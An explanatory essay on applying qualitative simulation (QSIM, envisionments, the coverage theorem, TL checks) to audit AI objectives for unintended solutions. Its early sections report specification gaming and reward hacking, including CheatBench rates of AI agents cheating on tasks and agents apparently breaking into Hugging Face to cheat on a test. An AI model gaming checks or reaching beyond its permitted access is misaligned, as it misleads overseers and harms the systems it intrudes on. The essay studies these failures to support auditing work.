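# Lessons from qualitative simulation for checking whether an AI objective has unintended solutions

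## Unintended solutions and the idea of listing every behavior

Qualitative simulation is a branch of artificial intelligence that began in the 1970s and 1980s. Its programs list every course of events that an imprecise description of a system allows. The description gives signs, orderings and directions of influence instead of exact numbers. For example, given only that water runs into a tank and that the outflow grows as the level rises, a program can work out that the level may settle below the rim, settle exactly at it, or reach it and spill over. Researchers call the full graph of such possibilities an envisionment. Most of the proofs in the field concern QSIM, an algorithm that the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers published in 1986.

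An AI system sometimes satisfies its objective in a way that nobody wanted or foresaw. If a program could list everything the system might do, developers could look for the bad solutions before they built anything. There appears to be no published attempt to do this for an AI objective, so any argument for or against it has to rest on what researchers have proved about such lists and what they have learned about objectives.

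### Objectives and unintended solutions

An objective is the score, reward or goal condition that developers build or train an AI system to satisfy. Its optimum is the behavior available to the system that satisfies it best. An unintended solution, or perverse optimum, is a behavior that satisfies the objective at least as well as the intended behavior does, but that the developers would reject.

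*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a task in which a robot arm had to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. Stacking the blocks earns that reward, but so does turning the red block upside down on the table, which is much easier and is what the arm learned to do. If the blocks are the same size, the face ends up about one block's height above the table either way. The definition includes the words "as well as" because an unintended solution can earn the same reward as the intended one and be easier to find.

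This worry dates back to at least 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who cannot easily interfere with a machine had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want (quoted in Van Roy's 2025 lecture notes, *Reward Learning*). The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called the failure "perverse instantiation". The EA Forum's one-line reference entry, *Perverse instantiation*, defines this as an AI meeting its goals in ways that go against its programmers' intentions.

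That definition covers the result and leaves out the mechanism. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, supplied one under the name "unforeseen maximum". In Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an encyclopedia entry of which Yudkowsky is the main author, a programmer has a real criterion of goodness, V, and writes down a simpler objective, U. The programmer thinks through some set of options, Π_N, and finds that the best of them by U is π₁. Since π₁ is also good by V, a machine that maximizes U looks like a fine idea. But the machine searches a different set, Π_M. It contains π₁, and it also contains an option π₀ that the programmer never considered, with

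E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁]

The machine can expect a higher score from π₀ than from π₁. If π₀ is much worse than π₁ by V, this is a problem for the programmer.

The entry's own example is a 2009 talk by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed that an AI should maximize its gains in compressing its sensory data, and expected this to motivate science and art. Yudkowsky objected from the audience that the AI could score much higher by building a device that encrypts very regular strings of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. The data look random until the key arrives, and then they compress to almost nothing. The programmer in this story ranks the listed options correctly, but the list is too short.

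People in machine learning now mostly use other terms. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behavior that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. "Reward hacking" means much the same thing, usually in a system that learns from a score. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies the term to a simulated boat that circled to collect power-ups and never finished its race. It also covers the AI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to cheat on a test.

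A system can also go wrong when its objective is correct. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) distinguishes misspecification (or "outer misalignment"), in which the objective differs from what the developers want, from misgeneralization, a form of "inner misalignment" in which the system learns something other than the objective. Its example is an image classifier that learned to recognize insects from natural photographs and may fail when an insect appears against an unusual background, because it has learned to associate foliage with insects. This can happen because training uses a finite sample of situations, and many different rules fit any finite sample.

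An audit of an objective can catch only misspecification. The insect classifier would pass because the behavior that best satisfies its objective is what its developers wanted, even though the trained system does something else. An audit can also err in the other direction. Maier and colleagues argue that training practically never delivers the exact optimum, so an audit may find a bad solution that a particular system would never have reached. This second error seems less serious, at least if the objective is easy to fix.

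### How often current models do this

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI agents, language models that can run commands and edit files, on assignments that each contained an opportunity to cheat. The assignments fall into ten categories, from mathematical research to board games. In one assignment, presented as a round in a geography tournament, the agent has to work out a camera's position from visual clues in a photograph. The photograph's metadata contains the path of a file with reference coordinates. Trying to read the file counts as cheating, but noticing the path does not. A language model or an automatic classifier labels each run, and a failed attempt to cheat can still count.

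An agent's overall score is the plain average of its ten category scores. Nine of these are the percentage of runs or tasks in which the agent tried to cheat. The tenth, for sycophancy, is how far the agent's probability estimates shift toward the user's opinions or interests.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall cheating score, at 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 the highest, at 77.9%. GPT-6 Astra scored about 47%. Cheating varied widely by task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in creative writing but cheated in 62% of mathematical research runs. GPT-6 Astra cheated in every run of the tedious computation tasks and in none of the drawing competition. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompt lowered GPT-6 Astra's score from 47.4% to 2.8%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 74.9% to 58.9%.

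These figures mostly describe what agents do when honest attempts keep failing, not how often they cheat in ordinary work. In several of the environments, honest work cannot pass. For example, the checker for the photograph task uses random coordinates unrelated to the real location, and the checker for a jigsaw-counting task rejects the true number of pieces. The figures also depend heavily on the model and the test. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a December 2026 tracker from the safety firm Gray Swan, in which the newer GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8% of scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed 62.8%.

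Phan and colleagues point out that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planted, which is the most important limit for auditing. Someone had to think of each opportunity. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes scanning a test for what it permits from auditing recorded runs for what agents did. Cheating rates come from recorded runs, so they cannot reveal an opening that no researcher has planted and no agent has yet found.

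### Why designers miss them

Part of the answer is simply that the outcomes people want have more conditions than they write down. Krakovna and colleagues note that a fuller objective for the Lego task would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Both conditions are obvious to anyone who has watched the arm flip the block.

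Other conditions are harder to see because they are assumptions about the world, not about the goal. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk, but a bug in the simulator let it hook its legs together and slide along the ground. They think the real problem was the designer's assumption that the simulated physics worked like real physics, rather than the bug itself. The designer probably made that assumption without noticing, and someone writing an objective for a city's traffic system could just as easily assume that the routing software has no security holes.

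Arbital adds the psychological explanation that people looking for ways to achieve U tend to search among normal options they would like, so they never consider strange and unpleasant ones. On this account, Schmidhuber thought of art and science but missed the encryption device because art and science are attractive and the device is weird. This is plausible, but the entry supports it only with anecdotes. The argument does not depend on this explanation, because Π_M is much larger than any set a person can think through.

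Testing can miss unintended solutions. A weak learning algorithm may fail to find an intricate one and settle on something close to the intended solution, while a stronger algorithm with the same objective finds it. Patching the objective can also fail, because blocking one unintended solution may leave similar ones available. Arbital predicts that a designer who adds a penalty for π₀ will often get a close variant of π₀ next. Luo and colleagues found something similar when they repaired tests for AI agents. After they blocked the route that an agent had used to reach protected information, the same information was still reachable by another route.

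An objective that is nearly right may not produce behavior that is nearly right. Van Roy gives a small example in which an agent moves among three states: a common state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1, and a goal with a large reward. The agent can reach the goal only through the stepping stone, and after each visit to the goal it returns to the common state, where it usually has a long wait before it can leave. Suppose the designer, knowing that the stepping stone leads somewhere good, gives it a small positive reward. For illustration, let the goal be worth 20, the wait average 100 steps, and the designer's reward for the stepping stone be 1 instead of −1. One full round takes about 102 steps, and the agent has three long-run options.

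| What the agent does | True reward per step | Designer's objective per step |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Crosses the stepping stone to the goal, repeatedly | 19/102, about 0.19 | 21/102, about 0.21 |
| Moves to the stepping stone and stays there | −1 | 1 |

The designer changed one number in a direction that seemed sensible, and the worst thing the agent can do now scores highest on the stated objective, by a factor of almost five.

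The table also shows why a complete list is appealing. A designer who has all three rows can find the bad policy by reading down the right-hand column, without having to imagine it first. The obstacles above then matter little, because the list includes strange options as well as normal ones, and no learning algorithm has to be strong enough to find them.

Real systems can behave in far too many ways to list each one with its numerical values, and designers seldom know those values. Qualitative simulation groups behaviors that differ only in their numbers into a single entry, and it can do this from a description without exact numbers.

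### What an audit by listing needs

Four things have to be in place before a list of behaviors can vouch for an objective, or condemn one.

The list must include everything the real system can do. If it omits the flipped block, the Lego objective passes the audit, and the designer is worse off than with no audit because a flawed objective has been certified. A list that a program generates from someone's model of the system could still omit behaviors that person overlooked. For example, if the model has no variable for which way up the block is, the list will not include an upside-down block.

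The entries must also be behaviors that the system could actually produce. If the top-ranked entry is one that the laws governing the system rule out, the designer may rewrite a good objective to prevent something that could never have happened. A few such entries are a nuisance, but if most of the list is like this, nobody will read it.

We also need a way to rank the entries by the objective. In the three-state example, this required arithmetic on numerical values. A qualitative entry may record only that one quantity rises while another falls. That is not enough to determine whether waiting on the stepping stone beats the trip to the goal, which depends on the size of the rewards and the length of the wait.

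Finally, someone has to recognize which of the high-ranking entries are unintended. The objective can't help, since the unintended solution scores at least as high on it as the intended one. Surprise is not a reliable guide either. The flipped block was unexpected, and so was Move 37, the pivotal move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished human experts in its second game against Lee Sedol. Krakovna and colleagues place the two at opposite ends of one spectrum and say there is no objective way to tell where on it a new solution belongs.

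## How a qualitative simulator lists behaviors

Programs that list behaviors from an incomplete description go back to 1975, when Johan de Kleer published the first paper on NEWTON, a program for textbook problems about a small object sliding along a surface. Earlier programs for school physics took the numbers from a problem's text and looked for equations to fit them. This often failed because the text assumes common knowledge. Kenneth Forbus's survey *Qualitative Physics* gives the example of a cable pulling a barge toward a dock, with the barge's deck 10 feet below the dock. Here "24 feet from the dock" means 24 feet along the water, and no equation contains that fact.

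NEWTON starts without numbers. *Early Qualitative Reasoning Systems* (Blackwell, 2000) explains that the program describes the block's speed as positive, negative or zero, and the track as sloping up, sloping down or level. From these descriptions, NEWTON works out which situations can follow which. Suppose the block slides down into a dip and up the other side, where the track ends. It may run out of speed and slide back, or it may reach the end and fly off. The signs don't determine which will happen, so NEWTON continues from both possibilities, building a tree of situations. De Kleer called this process envisioning.

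NEWTON could answer some questions from the tree alone. If no branch has the block leaving the track halfway down the slope, the block cannot leave it there. To find the conditions under which the block stays on the track, NEWTON used the fork in the tree to select the relevant equations and derived an inequality from them. *Multiple Representations of Knowledge in a Mechanics Problem-Solver* (de Kleer, 1977) explains that the program uses equations only where qualitative arguments are not enough.

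A numerical simulation follows one path at a time, and it is hard to know when the paths tried cover everything that can happen. Forbus repeats a story about the John Hancock building in Boston, whose windows tended to pop out in high winds. Supposedly the aerodynamic simulation would have predicted this if its angular steps had been half as large. In *QPE*, a paper on a later simulator, Forbus (1988) makes the same point about design in general, saying that the behaviors a designer chose not to explore could include a catastrophic one.

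### Components and processes

NEWTON's rules covered only objects on tracks. De Kleer and Brown (1982) made the method more general by building devices out of standard components. Their program, ENVISION, takes a diagram of connected parts and a library with one model for each type of part. Every quantity is +, 0 or −, and each model consists of sign equations, or "confluences". For a partly open valve the equation is dP + dA − dQ = 0, where dP, dA and dQ are the changes in the pressure across the valve, the area open to flow, and the flow. If the area grows and the flow stays the same, the pressure has to fall. A fully open or closed valve has different equations, and the model includes the conditions for moving between states. *A Framework For A Qualitative Physics* (Brown and de Kleer, 1984) reports successful runs on hundreds of devices and insists that a part's model must not presuppose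 how the whole device works. "Current flows when the switch is closed" is a bad model of a light switch, because a second switch on the same wire may be open. An audit of an objective would need the same rule, since a model written with the intended behavior in mind could easily exclude the unintended one.

Around 1980, Forbus tried to model steam plants by their components while working on a tutoring system for plant operators, and mostly failed. One reason, according to Forbus (1993), in *Qualitative process theory*, is that engineers explain such plants through physical processes that cut across the boundaries between parts. Boiling, for example, can use up all the water, and a fixed diagram of parts cannot show one of them disappearing. Forbus's *Qualitative Process Theory* therefore starts from processes such as flowing, heating and boiling. Each has conditions under which it runs and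 quantities that it raises or lowers. Liquid flow requires an open path and a higher pressure at the source than at the destination, and it lowers the amount of liquid at the source and raises it at the destination. The user describes the objects, and the program works out which processes can occur. Forbus also replaced the signs of quantities with their order relative to other values, because a simulator may need to compare a temperature with the freezing point, the boiling point and the temperature of the stove.

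### Describing a system in QSIM

All these programs have to derive a set of behaviors from a set of constraints. *Qualitative Simulation* (Kuipers, 1986) isolates that step. Its algorithm, QSIM, takes the constraints as given, which makes it possible to prove properties of the list of behaviors it produces.

A QSIM model consists of quantities that vary smoothly over time. Neither the quantities nor their rates of change ever jump, and each quantity changes direction only finitely many times in any bounded period. Each has a quantity space, an ordered list of landmarks that includes at least −∞, 0 and ∞. A quantity's value at any moment combines a position, either at a landmark or between two neighboring ones, with a direction, which is rising, steady or falling. For example, ⟨(32°F, 212°F), rising⟩ describes water warming between freezing and boiling. A qualitative state contains one such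 pair for every quantity.

QSIM also divides time into alternating points and intervals, so it describes a behavior at t₀, then over the interval (t₀, t₁), then at t₁, and so on. A new time-point occurs whenever a quantity reaches or leaves a landmark or changes direction. Between neighboring time-points, the description stays the same. QSIM gives the order of the time-points but not how much time passes between them.

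The constraints tie the quantities together. Kuipers (2001), in *Qualitative Simulation*, a later overview with the same title, lists these:

| Constraint | What holds at every moment |
|---|---|
| add x y z | x + y = z |
| mult x y z | x · y = z |
| minus x y | y = −x |
| d/dt x y | y is the rate of change of x |
| constant x | x does not change |
| M+ x y | y = f(x) for some unknown rising function f |
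| M− x y | y = f(x) for some unknown falling function f |

The last two are the main way to represent ignorance. In M+, f can be any smooth function whose slope is positive everywhere except possibly at the ends of its range, so x and y always rise, fall and stand still together. The modeler can also supply corresponding values, which are pairs of landmarks known to occur together. For water in a tank, M+ between amount and pressure with the pair (0, 0) means that more water gives more pressure and an empty tank gives none. The tank can be any shape for which that is true.

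An ordinary differential equation turns into constraints piece by piece. Kuipers uses the equation

u″ − u′ + arctan(ku) = 0

and gives each subexpression a name: f₁ = u′, f₂ = f₁′, f₃ = ku, f₄ = arctan f₃, which leaves f₂ + f₄ = f₁. These five small equations become two d/dt constraints, one mult, one M+ and one add. The only one that loses information is M+, which replaces arctan with "some rising function". The same five constraints therefore fit infinitely many equations, and a list of behaviors for the constraints has to serve for all of them.

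### One cycle, with a thrown ball

QSIM takes a state, finds every state that could come directly after it, and then does the same for each of those. Kuipers illustrates one cycle with a ball thrown straight up. The model includes height, velocity (the rate of change of height) and acceleration (the rate of change of velocity). Acceleration is fixed at g, which is negative because gravity pulls downward.

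Just after the throw, the height is positive and rising, the velocity is positive and falling, and the acceleration is steady at g. QSIM has to find what can be true at the moment this interval ends.

The simulator begins by looking up each quantity separately in a fixed table of transitions, which follows from elementary theorems about continuous functions. A quantity that is rising between two landmarks has four possible transitions, the most that any value in the table has. It can reach the upper landmark and stop there, reach it while still rising, keep rising between the landmarks, or stop between them. It cannot skip the landmark or start falling without first stopping.

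The ball's velocity has all four, in their falling versions. Its height has only two, still rising or stopped at some new value, because Kuipers leaves out the possibility of infinite height. The acceleration can only stay at g. This gives eight combinations:

| Height | Velocity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Still rising | Zero, steady | Conflicts with the height constraint |
| Still rising | Zero, still falling | Conflicts with the height constraint |
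| Still rising | Positive, steady | Conflicts with the velocity constraint |
| Still rising | Positive, still falling | Consistent, but nothing has changed |
| Steady at a new value | Zero, steady | Conflicts with the velocity constraint |
| Steady at a new value | Zero, still falling | Consistent |
| Steady at a new value | Positive, steady | Conflicts with the height constraint |
| Steady at a new value | Positive, still falling | Conflicts with the height constraint |

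QSIM first checks each constraint by itself instead of building this table, which would be enormous in a model with many quantities. The height must be rising if the velocity is positive and steady if the velocity is zero, which eliminates four of the eight pairs. Separately, the velocity must be falling because the acceleration is negative, which eliminates both options in which it is steady.

Next, QSIM compares constraints that share a quantity. The pair "height still rising, velocity positive and steady" satisfied the height constraint, but a steady velocity is no longer among the options left by the velocity constraint. QSIM therefore deletes that pair, and it deletes "height steady, velocity zero and steady" for the same reason. Kuipers borrowed this procedure from Waltz, who used it in computer vision to label the edges in a picture of a scene. The procedure saves a lot of work because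 deleting one pair eliminates every complete state that would have contained it.

QSIM then builds complete states from the remaining options, choosing one for each quantity so that the combination satisfies every constraint. This gives two complete states for the ball.

Finally, QSIM applies global filters, which check complete states and the history leading up to them. One filter drops a successor in which nothing has changed, such as the one where the ball is still rising and slowing down, because the preceding interval already covers it. Another checks for an earlier state in which every quantity has the same landmark and direction. If it finds one, QSIM links back to that state and marks the behavior as a cycle. A third ends a branch when some quantity reaches infinity.

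In the only remaining successor, the height is steady at a new value, the velocity is zero and still falling, and the acceleration is g. (Kuipers's paper lists the height as still rising at this moment, which must be a mistake, because the velocity is zero.) So the ball must reach a highest point, and QSIM derives this without numerical values for the ball's initial speed or the strength of gravity. QSIM deletes only combinations that contradict the constraints or the calculus behind the table, which is the basis of the coverage theorem.

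The cycle was fast even on 1980s hardware. A physiological model with 16 quantities and 14 constraints took about one second on a Symbolics 3600, a Lisp workstation.

After its highest point the ball falls, and under these constraints it would pass zero height and keep falling. To prevent this, the modeler has to make zero height a limit of the region where the constraints apply, and can add a different set of constraints for what happens beyond it.

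### Two tanks and three outcomes

The ball had only one possible future. In the main example of Kuipers's 2001 overview, there are three. Two tanks, A and B, stand side by side with a thin channel joining them at the bottom. Tank A is full, tank B is empty, and water starts to flow. The constraints are:

- The pressure in each tank rises with the amount of water in it (two M+ constraints).
- The pressure difference is A's pressure minus B's (add).
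- The flow from A to B rises with the pressure difference, and is zero when the difference is zero (M+).
- The flow is the rate of change of the amount in B, and minus the flow is the rate of change of the amount in A (minus, and two d/dt constraints).
- The two amounts add up to a total that does not change (add and constant).

Written as a single equation, this is

dB/dt = −dA/dt = f(p₁(A) − p₂(B))

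where f, p₁ and p₂ are unknown rising functions. The modeler also supplies two landmarks, AMAX and BMAX, for the capacities of the tanks. If the amount in B is at BMAX and still rising, the tank bursts and a different model takes over.

At the start, A has water and therefore pressure, while B has neither. The pressure difference is positive, so water flows from A to B. A's amount and pressure are falling and B's are rising, so the pressure difference and the flow must also be falling. Water keeps flowing, and these quantities keep changing in the same directions, throughout the first interval.

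Two things can end the interval. The flow can fall to zero, or B can fill up to its brim. Tank A cannot run dry first, because its pressure would then be lower than B's, and the pressure difference would already have passed through zero on the way. The flow can't level off while it is still positive either, since the pressures would still be moving toward each other. This leaves four combinations at t₁:

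| | Flow has stopped | Flow continues |
|---|---|---|
| B below its brim | Equilibrium with both tanks partly full | Nothing has changed, so QSIM drops it |
| B exactly at its brim | Equilibrium with B exactly full | B overflows and bursts |

In the bursting case, the new model has no pressure in tank B to hold back the flow, so A drains until it is empty.

All three outcomes are possible. Suppose the tanks have straight sides and equal widths, and A starts with 10 liters. The water levels out at 5 liters on each side if B has room for it. If B can hold 8 liters, it ends up partly full. If it can hold 5, it ends up exactly full, and if it can hold only 4, it overflows.

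The exactly full case requires a perfect coincidence, but it is listed just like the other two because an envisionment has no probabilities. Someone reading one for an audit couldn't tell a very unlikely behavior from a nearly certain one from the list alone.

In many real systems of this kind, the water would approach its final level ever more slowly without reaching it. QSIM allows for this by letting t₁ be infinity, so a behavior with only three states can cover all future time.

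An earlier version of the example, in Kuipers's 1986 paper, has only one outcome. Both tanks start with water at the same level, someone adds water to tank A, and both levels settle higher than before. The model sets no limit on how much tank B can hold, so the simulator cannot list an overflow. The later version has three behaviors because the modeler thought of the brim, though naming a brim is much easier than foreseeing everything that could happen at it.

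### Landmarks that appear during a run

When the tanks settle below the brim, the amount in A stops changing at a value between 0 and AMAX. No landmark exists there, so QSIM creates one, A-0, and inserts it into the quantity space, which becomes −∞, 0, A-0, AMAX, ∞. It does the same for the amount in B and for both pressures. It can also record A-0 and the new pressure P-0 as corresponding values, so in any later state where tank A holds the amount A-0, its pressure must be P-0. The thrown ball's highest point becomes a landmark in the same way.

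Other simulators of the 1980s used a fixed set of landmarks. Kuipers argues that this hides important differences. If a quantity oscillates and its peaks are not named as landmarks, the program cannot determine whether the second peak is higher than the first, so it cannot distinguish a growing oscillation from one that is dying out.

Forbus thinks Kuipers at first misdescribed these new landmarks. A boiling point marks a general boundary at which a different kind of thing starts to happen, whereas the height a ball reached on its third bounce is only a record of one particular history. Forbus still considers such records essential for some purposes. A doctor, for example, may need to compare a patient's cholesterol with last week's reading, not just with a generic safe level. Many objectives for AI systems also refer to facts about one particular run. "Leave the room cleaner than you found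 it" depends on how dirty the room was at the start, which a simulator cannot represent if its only landmarks for dirt are "none" and "too much".

A run may never end, because QSIM can keep creating landmarks. If a ball bounces a little lower each time, every bounce creates another landmark and the behavior keeps getting longer. QSIM stops when it has no states left to extend or when it reaches a resource limit.

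### All states, or those reachable from one start

QSIM works forward from a starting state, so it lists only behaviors that can follow from that state. Forbus calls a graph of the states reachable from a starting state, with the transitions among them, an attainable envisionment. A total envisionment includes every possible state and all the transitions among them. NEWTON produced attainable envisionments, while ENVISION and Forbus's later program QPE produced total ones.

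The two-tank model includes a rule for tank A overflowing, but if the simulation starts with A full and B empty, the rule never applies because water only leaves A. A total envisionment would also contain states in which B has the higher pressure, and from some of those, water flows back into A until A overflows.

The form of the output has also changed. NEWTON produced a tree, in which a repeated state appears each time it occurs. Forbus's program FROB, which reasoned about bouncing balls, used a graph in which a repeated state appears only once. A final state in the graph has no outgoing edges, and an oscillation is a loop. However, a path that goes around a loop several times may contain choices that contradict each other, so not every path is a possible history.

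A total envisionment is usually larger, and it also conflicts with creating landmarks because, as Kuipers points out, a program can generate all the states in advance only if the set of possible values is fixed. With fixed landmarks, an auditor's list can therefore cover every starting state, but it may be unable to show whether the room ended up cleaner than it began. A list from QSIM can show that, but only for the starting states the auditor thought to try. If nobody runs the two-tank model with B fuller than A, the results will not include the flood from tank A.

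## What the coverage guarantee allows an auditor to conclude

Kuipers (1985) reported in *The Limits of Qualitative Simulation* that a qualitative simulator provably lists every behavior a real system can have. This is the coverage guarantee, and an auditor could use it to show that a system cannot go wrong in a particular way. The simulator can also list impossible behaviors, although Kuipers and other researchers had hoped to prove that it would not.

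### The theorem and its proof

The theorem is number 5.2 in the 1986 paper by Kuipers. It starts from an ordinary differential equation

F[u(t), u′(t), …, u⁽ⁿ⁾(t)] = 0

with given starting values for u and its derivatives. Breaking the equation into pieces, as in the arctan example, gives a set of constraints C. Replacing the starting values with positions and directions gives a qualitative state S. Let T(C, S) be the tree of behaviors that QSIM builds from these two. Then, for any suitably smooth function u:

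If u solves the equation from those starting values, some behavior in T(C, S) describes u.

The same holds for every other equation and set of starting values that reduce to C and S.

A behavior describes u if we can assign a real number to each landmark and an actual time to each time-point, keeping both in order, so that every entry in the behavior is true of u. Suppose the two straight-sided tanks start with 10 liters in A, and B has room for 8. If the flow is proportional to the pressure difference, the amount in A after time t is 5 + 5e^(−rt), where r depends on the channel. The behavior in which both tanks end up partly full describes this solution, with AMAX = 10, BMAX = 8, the new landmark A-0 = 5, and t₁ = ∞.

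The proof follows a real solution through the algorithm. The solution fits the starting state, which is a coarser description of its starting values. Its next change is among the options QSIM generates, because the transition table contains every change that the intermediate value and mean value theorems allow. The remaining step is to check that no filter deletes the option that matches the solution.

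For example, consider the filter for addition. Suppose f + g = h at all times, and the landmarks p, q and r are values that f, g and h take at the same moment. Subtracting p + q = r gives

(f − p) + (g − q) = h − r

In the tank model, A is at AMAX when B is at zero, and the total amount of water never changes. So (A − AMAX) + (B − 0) must always be zero, and QSIM can use the signs of the terms alone to delete any proposed state in which B has gained water while A is still at AMAX. Every real solution satisfies the equation, so this filter can never delete one.

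Earlier simulators used collections of special rules instead. One such rule is that if x + y = z, all three are positive, and y and z are both falling toward zero, then y must reach zero first. Kuipers points out that it is hard to be sure that such a collection is complete and that each rule is correct. A missing rule leaves the auditor with some impossible behaviors in the list, but an incorrect one may delete a real behavior, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

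The other filters are also safe. Comparing neighboring constraints removes only options that could not be part of any complete state, and the global filters only drop duplicates or stop extending a branch that has already ended or begun to repeat, so no step removes the real solution. The proof covers only this "pure" version of QSIM. Kuipers also mentions optional filters, including one that rejects any behavior in which a quantity becomes infinite, on the grounds that some physical component would break first. An auditor would have to justify each optional filter separately.

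### A one-sided guarantee

Kuipers and Shults (1994), in *Reasoning in Logic about Continuous Systems*, treat a run of QSIM as the proof of a logical statement:

model and starting state → behavior 1 or behavior 2 or … or behavior n

Any real system that matches the model follows one of the n behaviors, though we don't know which. If none of them contains a particular failure, the system cannot fail that way. Kuipers describes this as having no false negatives, and mentions it when discussing the use of qualitative simulation to warn of "surprising or disastrous events".

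Suppose behavior 2 contains the failure. This does not yet show that the failure can happen, because the statement above would still be true if no real system ever followed behavior 2. A listed behavior is spurious if no equation matching the model can produce it, and the list does not show which behaviors are spurious. Kuipers therefore advises further analysis before treating several listed behaviors as possible futures.

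In the two-tank model, tank A does not overflow in any of the three behaviors, which proves that it will never overflow from this starting state, whatever the shapes of the tanks. Tank B overflows in one behavior, but the list alone does not prove that this can happen. The earlier numerical case, in which B can hold only 4 liters, does prove it. A concrete case like this is called a witness.

Forbus applies the same reasoning to a household robot that plans to cook supper. If the robot cannot find any way for the plan to burn the house down, the plan is reasonably safe. If it finds one, it needs more knowledge to decide.

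For some failures, a short argument can replace the list. In *Safety Verification Proofs for Physical Systems*, Loeser, Iwasaki and Fikes (1998) start from the unsafe state and look for a reason the system can't reach it. One of their examples is a bathtub with a steady inflow and an open drain, where the outflow is proportional to the volume of water V. The tub starts with some water and a rising level, and they want to prove that it never runs dry. If V were zero, the outflow would be zero, so V would be increasing. But then V must have been negative a moment earlier, which is impossible, so the tub can't reach the empty state from any possible earlier state.

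If the program finds no such obstacle, Loeser and colleagues conclude only that the system may be safe or unsafe. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they write that a system is unsafe if any state in its attainable envisionment violates the safety condition. That does not follow if the path to that state is spurious.

### Checking a list automatically

Three behaviors are easy to read through, but a larger model may have hundreds. *Proving properties of continuous systems* (Shults and Kuipers, 1997) describes a program called TL that checks statements against QSIM's output. The user writes these statements in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Two more words refer to the branches of the tree, where "necessarily p" is true if p holds on every path from the current state, and "possibly p" is true if p holds on at least one.

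If p is true on every path in the tree, an auditor can conclude that p is true of the real system, because the coverage theorem guarantees that the real solution follows one of those paths. But when TL returns true for "possibly p", the path that makes it true may be spurious. Shults and Kuipers therefore allow conclusions from "possibly" only when the tree has no spurious behaviors, which someone has to establish separately by finding a real solution for every path.

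A statement can mean "possibly" without containing the word. For example, "it is not true that B necessarily stays below its brim" means the same as "possibly, B does not stay below its brim". An auditor can check for this by rewriting the statement so that "not" applies only to basic facts about a state. If the rewritten statement contains no "possibly", the theorem applies.

The simulation must also have finished, with every branch ending in a state of rest, a repeated cycle, or a point where the model stops applying. If QSIM ran out of memory first, it may have missed a real behavior. QSIM may never finish simulating a spring that gradually loses energy, as with the bouncing ball. Turning off the creation of new landmarks and matching states more loosely always produces a finite, finished graph, and TL can check whether a given tree is finished.

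In one of the paper's examples, three billiard balls, A, B and C, move at constant velocity. A and B travel in the same direction at 2 units per second, and C crosses their paths at some speed between 1.5 and 3.5. B and C each start one unit from the point where their paths cross. Without numbers, QSIM lists 55 behaviors. With these speeds, an extension of QSIM that handles numerical ranges reduces the list to three, in which C passes ahead of B, passes behind it, or hits it.

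Shults and Kuipers put three statements to TL, and it finds all of them true:

- Necessarily, if B and C ever collide, they do so at 0.5 seconds.
- Necessarily, A and C never collide.
- Possibly, B and C collide at 0.5 seconds.

The first two conclusions follow from coverage alone. A and C can't collide because C would have to travel at exactly 2 units per second to meet A, and at that speed it hits B first. The third conclusion also requires that all three listed behaviors be real, which is easy to confirm here by choosing speeds of 3, 1.6 and 2 for C.

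Engineers can use the same method to check a design before they know all its details. Shults and Kuipers cite Kuipers and Åström, who used QSIM and TL to prove properties of controllers for a water tank and a chemical reactor.

An auditor could check some AI objectives in a similar way, although the paper does not discuss this. Suppose the designers of the Lego task had used a yes-or-no goal, met when the red block's bottom face is one block's height above the table. The auditor could use TL to check whether, necessarily and always, if the goal is met, the red block is on top of the blue one. If so, no system that matches the model can meet the goal without the red block being on top of the blue one.

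In this case the check should fail if the model includes which way up the block is, because the list would contain the flipped block. The failed check would not prove that the arm can flip the block, so the auditor would still need a witness, such as a run of the robot simulator in which the arm does it. If the objective is a score instead of a yes-or-no goal, the auditor also has to compare the scores of different behaviors, which neither the theorem nor TL does.

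### When only one behavior is listed

An auditor can also use coverage to prove that something will happen. If every behavior in a finished list includes an overflow, an overflow is certain. The simplest case is Kuipers's Corollary 5.4. If the constraints are consistent and QSIM lists only one behavior, the mechanism must behave that way.

If the constraints are consistent and the list has only one entry, that entry must be real, and the auditor doesn't need a witness to confirm it. Consistent constraints have at least one real solution, and the coverage theorem guarantees that the list describes it. For example, QSIM finds only one behavior for a thrown ball up to its highest point, so every ball that matches the model rises, stops and starts to fall.

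The consistency condition matters because if the constraints contradict each other, no system matches the model. Every statement about all matching systems is then true only because there are none, and an objective would pass any check. QSIM won't necessarily return an empty list in this case, because its filters don't catch every contradiction. Kuipers recommends proving consistency by finding a differential equation that fits the constraints. This is easy for the ball, since y″ = g fits, but it may be harder when a program assembles the constraints from a library of parts or processes.

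This corollary will probably help only rarely with AI objectives, because a system that can choose among several actions seldom has just one possible behavior.

### The contrast with numerical simulation

Numerical runs provide the opposite kind of evidence:

| | Finished qualitative list | Numerical runs |
|---|---|---|
| The failure appears | Nothing proved yet | The failure is possible in the simulated model, apart from rounding errors |
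| The failure does not appear | No system matching the model can fail this way | Nothing proved about values that nobody tried |

Loeser and colleagues note that engineers usually want a guarantee for a whole region of starting conditions, but a numerical simulator can only start from individual points. The simulator can therefore find unsafe behavior in the region but generally can't rule it out.

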